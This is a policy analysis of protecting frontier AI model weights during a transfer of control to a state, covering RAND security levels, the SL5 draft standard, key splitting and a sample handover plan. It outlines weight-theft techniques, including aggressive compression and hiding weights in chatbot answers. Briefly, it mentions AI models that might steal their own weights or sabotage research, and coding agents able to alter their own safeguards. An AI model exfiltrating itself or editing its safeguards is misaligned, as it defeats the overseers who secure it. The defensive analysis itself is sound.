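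## Raising a lab's security to withstand states before control passes

A lab could raise its security before anyone takes it over. The risk of loss would then be lower when the handover began, and a government that wanted the system only to protect it might no longer need to take it. But in 2026 no lab appears to be close to being able to stop a determined state, and some of the equipment needed to do so takes years to design and build.

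### What each level requires

RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used most of them against other kinds of target. Eight are probably beyond criminals and ordinary insiders but within reach of state intelligence services. A defence against one method may do nothing against another. For example, encryption can't stop a bribed administrator who holds the key. Several methods would work well during a handover, including finding a less secure copy and getting access with the organisation's approval.

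RAND's benchmarks show roughly what a lab needs at each security level. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products | No set number |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews | No set number |
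| SL3 | Access to weights only through a narrow software interface, a programme against insider threats, break-in tests by an elite outside team | 2 |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

Confidential computing uses chips that keep the weights encrypted outside a protected area and can prove which program is running inside it. A design paper from Anthropic explains how this could protect a model while it answers questions. The paper doesn't cover how to protect the model at other times, and a thief might still steal the weights from an insecure backup.

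The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The benchmarks for the top two levels are therefore informed guesses. In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

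### A design for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make that level achievable. Its draft standard of March 2026, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. This attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and can use infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades. That budget is at least five times what GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, so it makes sense only for a much more valuable target. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab that has almost fully automated its AI research.

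The lab would do its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network could link several sites, but all traffic between them would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. The weights would stay in weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks within the main one, each confined to a single building. The lab would train and run the model only inside these enclaves.

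Only code that the lab had tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave. Many researchers normally try out commands as they work, but they could not do so there. Experiments that AI models write and run would take place elsewhere on the air-gapped network, in confined areas without access to the weights.

The chips would check the signatures themselves and hide the weights from the computers that host them. Current chips don't fully do this. The protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's processor, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to resist physical attack. An attacker might also combine several approved operations to leak data, which current products can't prevent.

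The rooms would follow US standards for handling secret intelligence, with radio shielding, interlocking doors and no wireless devices.

The draft is only version 0.1 and concentrates on what a lab must plan years ahead. It includes no measures specifically against AI models that try to steal their own weights or sabotage research, although Thiergart and colleagues recognise the danger and expect many of its defences to help. They also require the lab to screen all outside data for hidden attacks on its models, but admit that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker.

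### Slowing a thief down

Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data could leave, which would slow a thief even if every alarm failed. Sending out two terabytes would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief can shorten that time by compressing the weights first. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this on two small open models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). They divided the weights into groups and replaced each group with the nearest match from a short list of patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors the same way, rebuilt the model and trained it further.

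The smaller model had 1.5 billion weights, normally stored at 16 bits each. The method reduced this to 1.15 bits, about 14-fold compression. After retraining on a billion tokens, the compressed model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model given the same training from random weights scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the compressed weights had kept most of the original's knowledge.

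Compression worked less well on a model with 7 billion weights, whose score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues had retrained it on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, which may explain part of the loss. They suggest that larger models are easier to compress, and that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold. But for that model they measured only how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the compressed model performed.

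| Limit on outgoing data | Two terabytes, uncompressed | Compressed 14-fold | Compressed 160-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 19 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 13 days | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years | 132 days | 12 days |

The last column is speculative, since nobody has shown that a frontier model would still work after 160-fold compression. The 14-fold column is more plausible, but it too assumes that a result from a very small model holds for one several hundred times larger. It also assumes that the two-terabyte file stores each weight in 16 bits. If the lab had already compressed the file, the thief would gain less by compressing it further.

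Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to set its own limit according to the size of its model. A cautious lab would base the limit on the smallest version of the model that a thief could use, rather than on the size of its own files.

How low the limit can go depends on what the lab needs to send out. At 1 megabit per second, an enclave could send about 20,000 words of plain text a second, which may be enough for internal research. A public chatbot needs far more. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which requires about 280 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could steal two terabytes in 16 hours. RAND's experts disagreed about this trade-off. Some thought limiting output was extremely useful and would cost little, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

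A thief who wants to avoid notice can use only part of the capacity. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who has already broken into a chatbot's servers and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake accounts. If the thief has 200,000 accounts, their upper estimate, and can use a tenth of the text for hidden data, sending all the weights of a 1.8-trillion-weight model would take 6,000 days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, the thief would succeed about 0.2% of the time. Compressing the weights 32-fold would shorten the theft to 188 days and raise the chance of success to 83%. The model assumes that the daily chance of detection stays the same however much the thief sends, so it probably overstates the thief's chances.

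Brown and colleagues also tried three defences. Training a model to be harder to compress added only 3–10% to the thief's costs. Continually rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together, was also weak because a thief can undo much of the rearrangement mathematically. The most promising defence was a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made. It survived further training, but they didn't test it against a thief who was trying to remove it. If the old and new holders' copies had different watermarks, investigators could tell which institution had lost the weights, although a watermark can't prevent the theft.

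### Carrying the weights to a new owner

Under the draft standard, a lab that needs to move more data out of an enclave than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted physical media. The rule is meant for a lab moving weights between its own buildings, but a new owner would also have to carry the weights out on encrypted drives unless it took over the building and kept them in the enclave.

Sending every legitimate transfer by courier would make it much easier to tell a theft from an ordinary migration, because any large flow of data out of the enclave would be suspicious. The lab could also count the drives, record who carried them and send the key separately, so that a thief who stole only a drive could not use its contents.

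Once the drives arrive, the weights are only as safe as the site that holds them, so the new owner needs an enclave as secure as the lab's before the drives leave. If the lab keeps training the model after that, it has to send the later version separately.

The same rule makes it hard to train one model across several buildings, because the computers normally exchange far more data than the limit would allow. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day on physical drives, but they call this speculative.

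### What the companies have promised and what they have shown

None of the leading companies' 2025 safety frameworks promised SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard meant to stop most thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. OpenAI's framework committed the company to halting development of any model that reached the "critical" level of capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Google DeepMind's framework recommended roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate a team of AI researchers, but this is not evidence that SL4 is in place.

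There is much less public evidence of what the companies do. In its report on algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an unnamed lab, possibly a hypothetical one, that limits outgoing data from employees' devices, restricts which programs can run on them and requires several people to approve access to especially sensitive assets. Its security is designed to resist non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not states. The lab's AI coding agents can also read the code of their own safeguards and could technically try to change it.

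Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, write that well-resourced state-backed attackers can already steal model weights and that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5. This is the judgement of policy researchers rather than a test result, but the SL5 Task Force, which works with the labs' own security staff, also thinks that current best practice falls short of SL5.

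In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware for weights among the ten most important areas for further work, which suggests neither is mature yet. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI labs, so they have a commercial interest in labs doing more testing. No outside body appears to have publicly certified a frontier lab at SL4 or SL5.

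### The need may come first

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. But some forecasters expect AI to automate AI research in 2027. Fist and colleagues cite OpenAI's aim of a true automated researcher by March 2028, and they note that Anthropic's chief executive predicted in January 2026 that AI might be building its successors without human help in one to two years. They also cite a simple model that puts near-complete automation as late as 2032, so the labs may have more time than their leaders expect.

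The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, Security Level 5 (SL5) will probably arrive after automated AI research. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from the research training programme MATS, describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier labs and says the technology will be needed in one to two years.

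The six-month target applies only to a lab that has already prepared the building, the chips and the staff. Chip designers have to include the security features before they finish a design, because a lab can't add them afterwards. A government that decided in mid-2027 to take over an unprepared lab could not bring it to SL5 by the end of the year, however much it spent.

Securing a data centre that only runs finished models looks like an easier part of the problem. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, such a centre could achieve very high security with existing technology. It would have fixed software, few connections and devices that let data pass in only one direction. Fist and colleagues want the US government to build one to hold highly sensitive weights if necessary. They cite RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger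 version. The facility could protect a model that the government wanted to use, but researchers could not train the next one there.

### Whether to harden first or move first

The earlier model of *h*, the yearly rate of loss, can show which order is safer. Suppose that hardening takes *D* years and lowers the lab's rate from *h*₀ to *h*₁, and that the new holder's site is already at *h*₁. As before, the handover takes *d* years and multiplies the rate by *m*. A lab that hardens first spends *D* years at *h*₀, then goes through the handover at *m*·*h*₁. A lab that moves first goes through the handover at *m*·*h*₀, and the system then spends *D* years at *h*₁. Hardening first has the lower total when

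*D*·*h*₀ + *m*·*d*·*h*₁ < *m*·*d*·*h*₀ + *D*·*h*₁

which simplifies to *D* < *m*·*d*, as long as *h*₁ is lower than *h*₀. If a six-month handover triples the rate, hardening first is safer when it takes less than 18 months. The table uses the earlier illustrative rates of 0.04 and 0.01 a year, and gives the chance of a loss by the time both steps are complete.

| Time needed to harden | Harden first | Move first, to a site that is ready | Move first, to a site that must then harden |
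|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.4% | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| 18 months | 7.2% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 30 months | 10.9% | 8.1% | 14.8% |

A lab that could reach SL5 in six months should therefore almost always do so before the handover. If it would need two and a half years, handing over first is safer, but only if the new holder already has a secure site. A state project to train new models would need the same specialised chips and buildings as the lab, so it might not be ready any sooner. The calculation also leaves out the risks of hardening itself. Contractors and new equipment give attackers new opportunities, and a state may make more attempts to steal the weights if it learns that its chance is about to end.

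Hardening also slows research, but nobody can yet say by how much. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration, and about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable. The Task Force's recruitment page lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap as work still to do. A lab can postpone most of the slowdown by preparing an enclave but not enforcing the strictest rules until a handover approaches. It would still have to pay for the building and chips years before a handover that might never happen.

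A company that doesn't want to give up its system could also use hardening as an excuse for delay. There is always another weakness to fix, and experts don't agree on what SL5 requires. The draft standard would let a company's own security chief approve its secure facilities, although Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification means much. If a lab does reach SL5, its owners can fairly argue that security no longer justifies a takeover. If it says only that it is making progress, an outside assessor should test its security by a fixed date, and the government should decide in advance what will happen if it fails.

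## Two-person rules and split keys during a transfer

Stronger physical and hardware security keeps outsiders away from the weights, but it can't stop an administrator who is authorized to access them from misusing them. During a handover, the old and new institutions both have such administrators. A safer arrangement requires several people, from more than one institution, to agree before anyone can copy the weights or start the model.

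### Two people and a lock

The US armed forces don't leave one person alone with a nuclear weapon. Under their two-person rule, each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive AI models. A lab's software could hold every request to copy weights until someone other than the requester approved it.

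A two-person rule gives no protection if neither person checks. In August 2007, Air Force crews at Minot in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing the warheads were dummies. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake, although several teams should have inspected the missiles. Staff who approve hundreds of large file transfers during a migration could easily stop checking them too.

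In the late 1950s the United States began supplying nuclear weapons for its NATO allies' aircraft and missiles while keeping custody of the warheads. The Thor missiles in Britain had a dual-key system, in which a British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead. American control was sometimes much weaker. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who toured NATO bases with members of Congress in 1960, saw allied fighters loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young American soldier with a rifle.

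In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, now called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in NATO. They block the arming circuit until someone enters a code, and later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. A lock can work even if someone overpowers the guard, but it depends on how people choose and handle the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that the Minuteman code was eight zeros until 1977 so that it could never delay a launch, but the Air Force denies this.

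### Civilians with the cores, soldiers with the bombs

The United States also divided the weapons themselves. From 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission had custody of the whole stockpile. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the armed forces objected that they needed instant access to the bombs and practice in handling them. The director of Los Alamos replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain.

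A bomb of that period was useless until someone inserted its nuclear core, so a compromise was possible. In August 1950 the government began moving the non-nuclear parts to bases in Britain in military custody, while the Commission kept the cores.

The compromise soon eroded, according to a Commission paper forwarded in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961). In June 1953 President Eisenhower gave the military enough cores to match the parts it already had, because those parts were useless unless cores were readily available. From June 1956 military officers could act as the Commission's custodians, so military personnel could be in charge of both the cores and the other parts. Newer designs also sealed the core inside the weapon. According to *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012), the Commission held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took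 office in 1953. By the time he left, the stockpile had grown to some 18,000, and his orders had left the Commission with less than a tenth of it.

A similar division within the United States lasted longer. In January 1969 state National Guard units ran more than half of the air defence missile sites in the continental United States. The Guard units could not have custody of the nuclear warheads, so a federal detachment at each site controlled access to the plug that armed them.

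### Splitting a key into shares

Encryption lets a lab divide a model in much the same way. Terabytes of encrypted weights are useless without a key about 78 digits long, and the lab can divide that key among several people. Doing this with ordinary locks quickly becomes impractical. If eleven scientists want any six of them, but no fewer, to be able to open a cabinet, they need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solves the problem by encoding the key in a curve and giving each person one point on it, so that any six points are enough to recover the key.

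To share a secret among five people so that any three can recover it, the lab makes the secret *a* in the curve *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², chooses *b* and *c* at random, and gives each person a different point on the curve. Any three points are enough to determine the curve, and therefore *a*. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of people.

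Suppose the secret is 7, the prime is 17, and the random numbers are 3 and 5. The curve is 7 + 3*x* + 5*x*².

| Holder (*x*) | Value of the curve | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 16 |
| 3 | 61 | 10 |
| 4 | 99 | 14 |
| 5 | 147 | 11 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results. These multipliers cancel the *x* and *x*² terms and leave only *a*:

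3 × 15 − 3 × 16 + 10 = 7

Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers. Holders 1 and 2 alone can compute only 45 − 48, and would still need to add a third share they don't know. That share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret is too, and the two of them know no more about it than someone with no shares.

### How many shares, and how many to unlock

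Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupted during the handover, independently of the others. A thief needs at least three of the five, so the chance of compromise is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

The same formula gives the chance of a lockout, which happens when at least three of the five holders are unavailable. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, that chance is 0.86%.

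| Shares needed | Chance of compromise | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 (dual-key) | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

Dual-key custody protects well against theft but has by far the highest chance of lockout. Requiring any three of five keys makes both theft and lockout less likely than relying on a single keyholder.

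These figures are much too optimistic if the holders aren't independent. Suppose three of the five work for the same company, and there is a 2% chance that its management orders them to combine their shares or that a spy in its IT department copies all three. The chance of compromise rises to about 2.1%, eighteen times the figure for independent holders, and the two outside holders can't prevent it. A mass dismissal at cutover could also remove all three at once and lock everyone out. The military "custodians" of 1956 had the same weakness. AI agents that run on the same model should count as one holder, because an attack that works on one would probably work on all of them.

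A lab can split the key twice to prevent either institution from acting alone. It first splits the key into two halves, both of which are needed, and gives one to each institution. Each institution then divides its half among five of its own people, any three of whom can restore it. With the rates above, the chance that a thief gets both halves is about one in 750,000. The chance of a lockout doubles to 1.7%, and either institution can now deliberately block the other.

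### Giving the shares to new holders

The easiest way to add new holders is to give them more points on the same curve. Shamir points out that this leaves the existing shares unchanged, which is convenient when an executive joins a company but dangerous in a handover, because the old holders' shares still work. With five old and five new holders, a thief can use any three of ten shares instead of any three of five, and the chance of compromise rises from 0.12% to 1.15%.

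It is much safer to give the new holders points on a different curve with the same secret. A thief then can't combine old and new shares. While both sets are valid, the thief needs three shares from the same set, so the chance of success only doubles, to 0.23%.

The old holders can create the new curve without anyone assembling the key, by a method that cryptographers developed in the 1990s. Three old holders each treat their own share as a secret and split it among the five new holders, using a fresh random curve. Each new holder therefore receives three numbers and combines them with the same multipliers as before. If new holder 1 receives 2, 4 and 15, for example, the new share is

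3 × 2 − 3 × 4 + 15 = 9

With one choice of random curves, the five new shares are 9, 6, 15, 2 and 1. The first three give 3 × 9 − 3 × 6 + 15 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 7, the original secret, when divided by 17. Combining two old shares with one new one gives a wrong answer. A dishonest old holder could spoil the process by sending false numbers, so practical versions include checks. The new holders should also prove that they can unlock a test file.

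Resharing doesn't change the secret, so any three of the five old shares still reveal it. The old holders must therefore destroy their shares. Nobody can prove that a share has no copy, but the scheme tolerates some failures. If any three holders destroy their shares, the remaining two shares can't reveal the secret. If each old holder independently has a 20% chance of forgetting or cheating, there is a 5.8% chance that at least three usable shares survive.

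The new institution has to re-encrypt the weights with a new key so that the old shares can't be used to decrypt them. Even then, anyone who gathers enough of the old shares can decrypt a forgotten backup that still uses the old key.

### The internet's root key

Few groups have shared control of a critical key for as long, or as publicly, as the people who look after the internet's root signing key. When someone types a web address, their computer looks up a numerical address in the domain name system. Digital signatures let the computer check that the answer is genuine, and every chain of signatures leads back to the root key. A thief with this key who could also intercept someone's traffic might send them to a false site without failing the signature check.

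In 2008 a diagram on a US government website, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, suggested giving fragments of the key to several organisations. The system that began in 2010 gives one operator custody of the key but makes that operator depend on outsiders. The operator, which works under the name IANA, is part of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. Verisign, a company that maintains the root of the naming system, has a separate key for daily use. A month or two before each ceremony, it sends its upcoming keys for signing, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).

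The DNS root key ceremonies usually take place four times a year, at one of two sites in the United States. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the root key stays inside a hardware security module, a device that is never connected to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* requires the presence of at least three outside "cryptographic officers", an auditor, two people to open the two safes, and enough staff that nobody is alone in the secure rooms.

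IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds:

- Three of a site's seven officers can switch on its security modules. Their smartcards stay in safe deposit boxes at the site, and the officers have the keys to the boxes. The cards all use the PIN 11223344, which the policy prints, so the PIN adds no secrecy.
- Five of seven other people, the recovery share holders, can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share.

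None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, and they must come from separate organisations. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists their names. One of the original recovery holders, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in 2021 and was not replaced until 2022. Until then, restoring the key would have required five of the six remaining holders.

The outsiders have less control than you would expect from the numbers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film themselves and drill open the safe deposit boxes if the officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire. Staff can bypass the officers, though not secretly if they follow the rules. If the key is lost, staff can generate a new one and publish it. An AI lab that lost the only key to its encrypted weights could not do the same,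 because a new key would not decrypt the existing files.

DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010) notes that ICANN ran the root key in 2010 on behalf of the US Department of Commerce. US oversight ended on 1 October 2016, when the department let its contract with ICANN expire. Four states had sued to stop the change, but a federal judge rejected their request the day before.

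The government gave up its authority without the key having to move, and the same outsiders kept their cards and shares. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists ordinary ceremonies on 11 August and 27 October 2016, and no replacement of an officer or share holder between February 2016 and October 2017. This transfer is encouraging for a handover between governments, but it was an easy case because both institutions wanted the change and had planned it for more than two years.

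Replacing the key itself has been slower. Staff generated the latest key in April 2024. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, computers that update automatically should have begun to trust it on 10 February 2025, and it took over signing on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the switch went as planned, though it affected some systems. It also reports that ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

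For 23 months, a thief could have used either the old key or the new one. ICANN accepted this risk because a sudden change would have cut off every system that did not yet have the new key. A lab has far fewer systems to update, so it could make the overlap much shorter.

The original plan was to change the root key every three years, but eight years passed between the 2018 and 2026 changes. ICANN blames the pandemic, which forced the officers to attend remotely, and a move to new security modules. In April 2020 staff signed enough keys for nine months instead of three, and the next ceremony took place in February 2021. Even so, IANA (2026) reports that the latest audit of the root key was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions. Auditors check whether the operator follows its procedures, so their findings don't show that the procedures would defeat a determined state.

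### A running model has no lock

Splitting a key protects a model only while the model is switched off, because the chips need decrypted weights to run it. If three key holders start a chatbot in January and it runs all year, its weights stay decrypted in the chips' memory until December, and an intruder who can read that memory doesn't need any of the key shares. Split keys are still useful for protecting backups and drives on their way to a new owner, and for controlling who can restart a model after the cutover.

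Cryptographers can also split the weights themselves and run the model on the pieces, using machines that belong to different institutions. So far, this has been much too slow for ordinary use with large language models.

The root key avoids the problem because it is used inside the security module. But that key is only 256 bytes long, and a two-terabyte model is about eight billion times larger. Protecting the model the same way would mean putting much of a computing cluster inside tamper-resistant hardware, which goes beyond the weight enclaves that labs might build around it.

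Nobody appears to sell such hardware for a frontier model. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a tamper-proof module for weights, but engineers have yet to design and build one. Thiergart and colleagues point to a promising 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, in which the AI chip protects its own memory without relying on the security of the host computer's processor.

If chips like this become available, several institutions could share control of a running model. The holders would send their shares directly to chips that had proved which program they were running, so no person would see the whole key. The chips could also stop running the model unless enough holders renewed their permission. But if three of five holders had to renew every week, the rates used above would give a 36% chance of at least one lockout in a year. A grace period of a few days would reduce that chance, but it would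 also let a seized model run a few days longer.

### Collusion, coercion and deadlock

Three corrupt holders can meet in private and rebuild a key without anyone else finding out. The root key's operator makes this harder by keeping the officers' cards in safes at the sites, so that corrupt officers would also need help from the staff. An AI lab could do the same, and could also wait a day or two after each request to unlock the weights, which would give an honest holder time to object.

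A government can also arrest holders on its territory or order them to give up their shares. The root key's seven recovery holders come from six countries, and only two are American, so no single government could easily compel five. Publishing their names builds public trust, but it also lets an attacker learn whom to threaten. A lab could give its holders' names to an inspector instead.

Shamir warned in 1979 that veto power can paralyse a group. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can block the rest, and in a dual-key scheme, either holder can block the other. A seller that regretted the sale, or a buyer that wanted a lower price, could refuse to unlock the weights until the other side agreed to its terms.

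Giving a key share to an independent inspector can break a deadlock between the old and new institutions. If each of the three holds one share, and any two shares can unlock the weights, neither institution can act alone or permanently block the other. The inspector could help either institution take the system from the other, so both have to trust it. They should choose the inspector before the handover starts, because they may not agree on one once they are fighting over the weights.

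## In what order to carry out a transfer

Other safeguards depend on timing, as the choice of an inspector does. Replacing the keys achieves little if a forgotten backup still uses the old ones, and a rule about who gives orders comes too late if two people are already giving them.

Published proposals cover parts of the order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes controlling advanced chips in four phases. Governments would register every chip, then record who is responsible for it, then require security features in the hardware, and finally withhold chips from states outside the agreement. The last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. Weights should also be counted first, but the proposal puts hardware security third mainly because engineers need time to develop it.

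*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* assumes that the state already controls the project. It recommends formal checkpoints that the project can pass only with positive evidence of safety, and prepared responses to weight theft and internal power grabs. *America's Superintelligence Project* proposes vetting everyone on a state project for a security clearance and deciding what to do with researchers who don't qualify.

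The nine steps below draw on these ideas, but the order as a whole is an inference from nuclear, corporate and government cases, and nobody has tested it on a frontier lab.

### Nine steps for an invented company

Suppose a company called Larkmoor agrees to pass its best model to a new state agency. Larkmoor has 2,000 staff, 300 of whom work with the weights. The agency has 40, most of whom already have clearances. It plans to build its own data centre, but the model will stay in Larkmoor's for the first year.

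| Step | Start when | Finished when | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take inventory | Both sides have chosen an inspector | Two separate searches suggest that less than one copy is missing | Search again |
| 2. Secure the system where it stands | A first list of copies exists | Government hackers spend four weeks trying to steal a decoy file and can't | Fix the weakness and repeat the test |
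| 3. Vet the receivers | The agency has named its team | Two cleared agency people can cover every shift | Replace those who fail, or wait |
| 4. Settle staff terms | The money is in the bank | Two people who can do each essential job have signed | Improve the offer or train replacements |
| 5. Name who commands at every hour | Both sides have agreed on a date | Every administrator rejects a false order in a rehearsal | Larkmoor stays in command |
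| 6. Replace the keys | Steps 1 to 5 are complete | The new holders unlock a test file, and every listed copy uses the new key | Go back to the old key, which the inspector has kept sealed |
| 7. Pass authority while the weights stay put | Every shift has full staff | Administrators carry out the agency's first order | Authority returns to Larkmoor on terms signed in step 5 |
| 8. Watch the overlap | The minute of cutover | Six weeks pass with an explanation for every large transfer | Block copying and extend the overlap |
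| 9. Revoke access and destroy old copies | The agency has run the system unaided for two weeks | Old accounts and keys no longer work, and the inspector has a record of each deletion | Only the inspector's sealed backup remains |

Either side can still stop or undo the handover during the first eight steps. The ninth step comes last because nobody can restore a destroyed copy or easily win back an engineer whom the agency has locked out.

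Several steps run at the same time. In weeks 1 to 4, two teams each find 30 copies of Larkmoor's weights, 29 of which are on both lists. Together they have found 31, and the estimated total based on the overlap is 31.03, so the search passes. Staff fix any obvious security hole as soon as they find it, even if the list isn't complete.

By week 8 Larkmoor has cut the 31 copies to four, limited outgoing data, looked for intruders and begun sending its logs to the inspector. The government's hackers then attack until week 12. Larkmoor won't reach SL5 by then unless it began preparing years earlier, so the agency has to decide beforehand what level it will accept. Meanwhile, the agency finishes vetting its own 40 people, which it can do without telling Larkmoor's staff.

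The two institutions announce the handover in week 12, and every employee gets an offer that morning. Larkmoor's 300 people start applying for clearances only then, because few people will describe their debts and relatives on a government form before they know whether they have a job. Investigations take 14 weeks and decisions, at 60 a week, take another five, so the last answer comes in week 31. People who can't get a clearance move to jobs outside the secret compartments, on full pay.

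Larkmoor, the agency and the inspector each receive one share of a new key in week 32. Any two shares unlock the weights, so neither Larkmoor nor the agency can unlock them alone or block the cutover.

The cutover takes place at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday in week 33. Larkmoor's chief executive is in command until then and the agency's director takes over from that minute, each with a named deputy. No files move at the cutover, and nobody has a reason to move the weights during the next six weeks, so any large transfer sets off an alarm that reaches both institutions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests modeling urgent warnings of this kind on CRITIC, a US system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

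The last old accounts close in week 41. When the agency's own data centre is ready, one institution with a single chain of command will move the weights there as a separate job.

### Moving the weights or the staff first

Officials may want to move the weights first, in case the deal collapses. Doing so makes theft easier, because a second complete copy exists before anyone has tested the new site. It also makes loss more likely, because engineers start copying files before they know how many copies exist. If the deal then fails, the agency can't prove that it has kept nothing. Moving the weights first makes sense when the old site will soon become much more dangerous, for example because an army is approaching or a bankrupt host is about to shut down.

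If the staff move first, the weights stay behind with few people to guard or run them, as happened at Inflection. Engineers may also take insights to a rival if they have to choose an employer before anyone has settled their terms. But the agency should hire the staff first if a competitor is about to hire the whole team, since it could otherwise be left with a model it can't operate. In that case, it could sign contracts with everyone at once and leave half of each team at the old site until the cutover.

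Passing authority before vetting the receivers makes seizure easier, because administrators who have just learned they have a new commander can't easily tell a genuine demand for access from a false one. Revoking access first risks a lockout, as the Department of Energy found with its nuclear weapons staff in 2025.

### What presidential transitions show about early vetting

In presidential transitions, the United States has tried vetting receivers early. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the 36-day legal dispute over the 2000 election cut the normal transition period in half and hampered George W. Bush's team in recruiting, clearing and confirming senior officials. It added that deputy cabinet officers weren't in place until the spring of 2001, and that the Senate didn't confirm critical officials below them until the summer, if then.

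On September 11, 2001, only 57% of 123 top posts at the Pentagon and the Justice and State departments had confirmed officials, according to *What the 9/11 Commission Found* by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-partisan group that studies government. The Senate had confirmed 45% of those officials within the previous two months, so fewer than a third of the posts were held by someone confirmed before then.

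A full-length transition might not have prevented the attacks. The Commission also found "significant continuity" in counterterrorism. The White House coordinator, Richard Clarke, kept his job and his entire staff, and the heads of the CIA and FBI stayed on. On 25 January Clarke asked for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, but it wasn't held until 4 September. The same group met often on other subjects in those months, so empty posts can't fully explain the delay.

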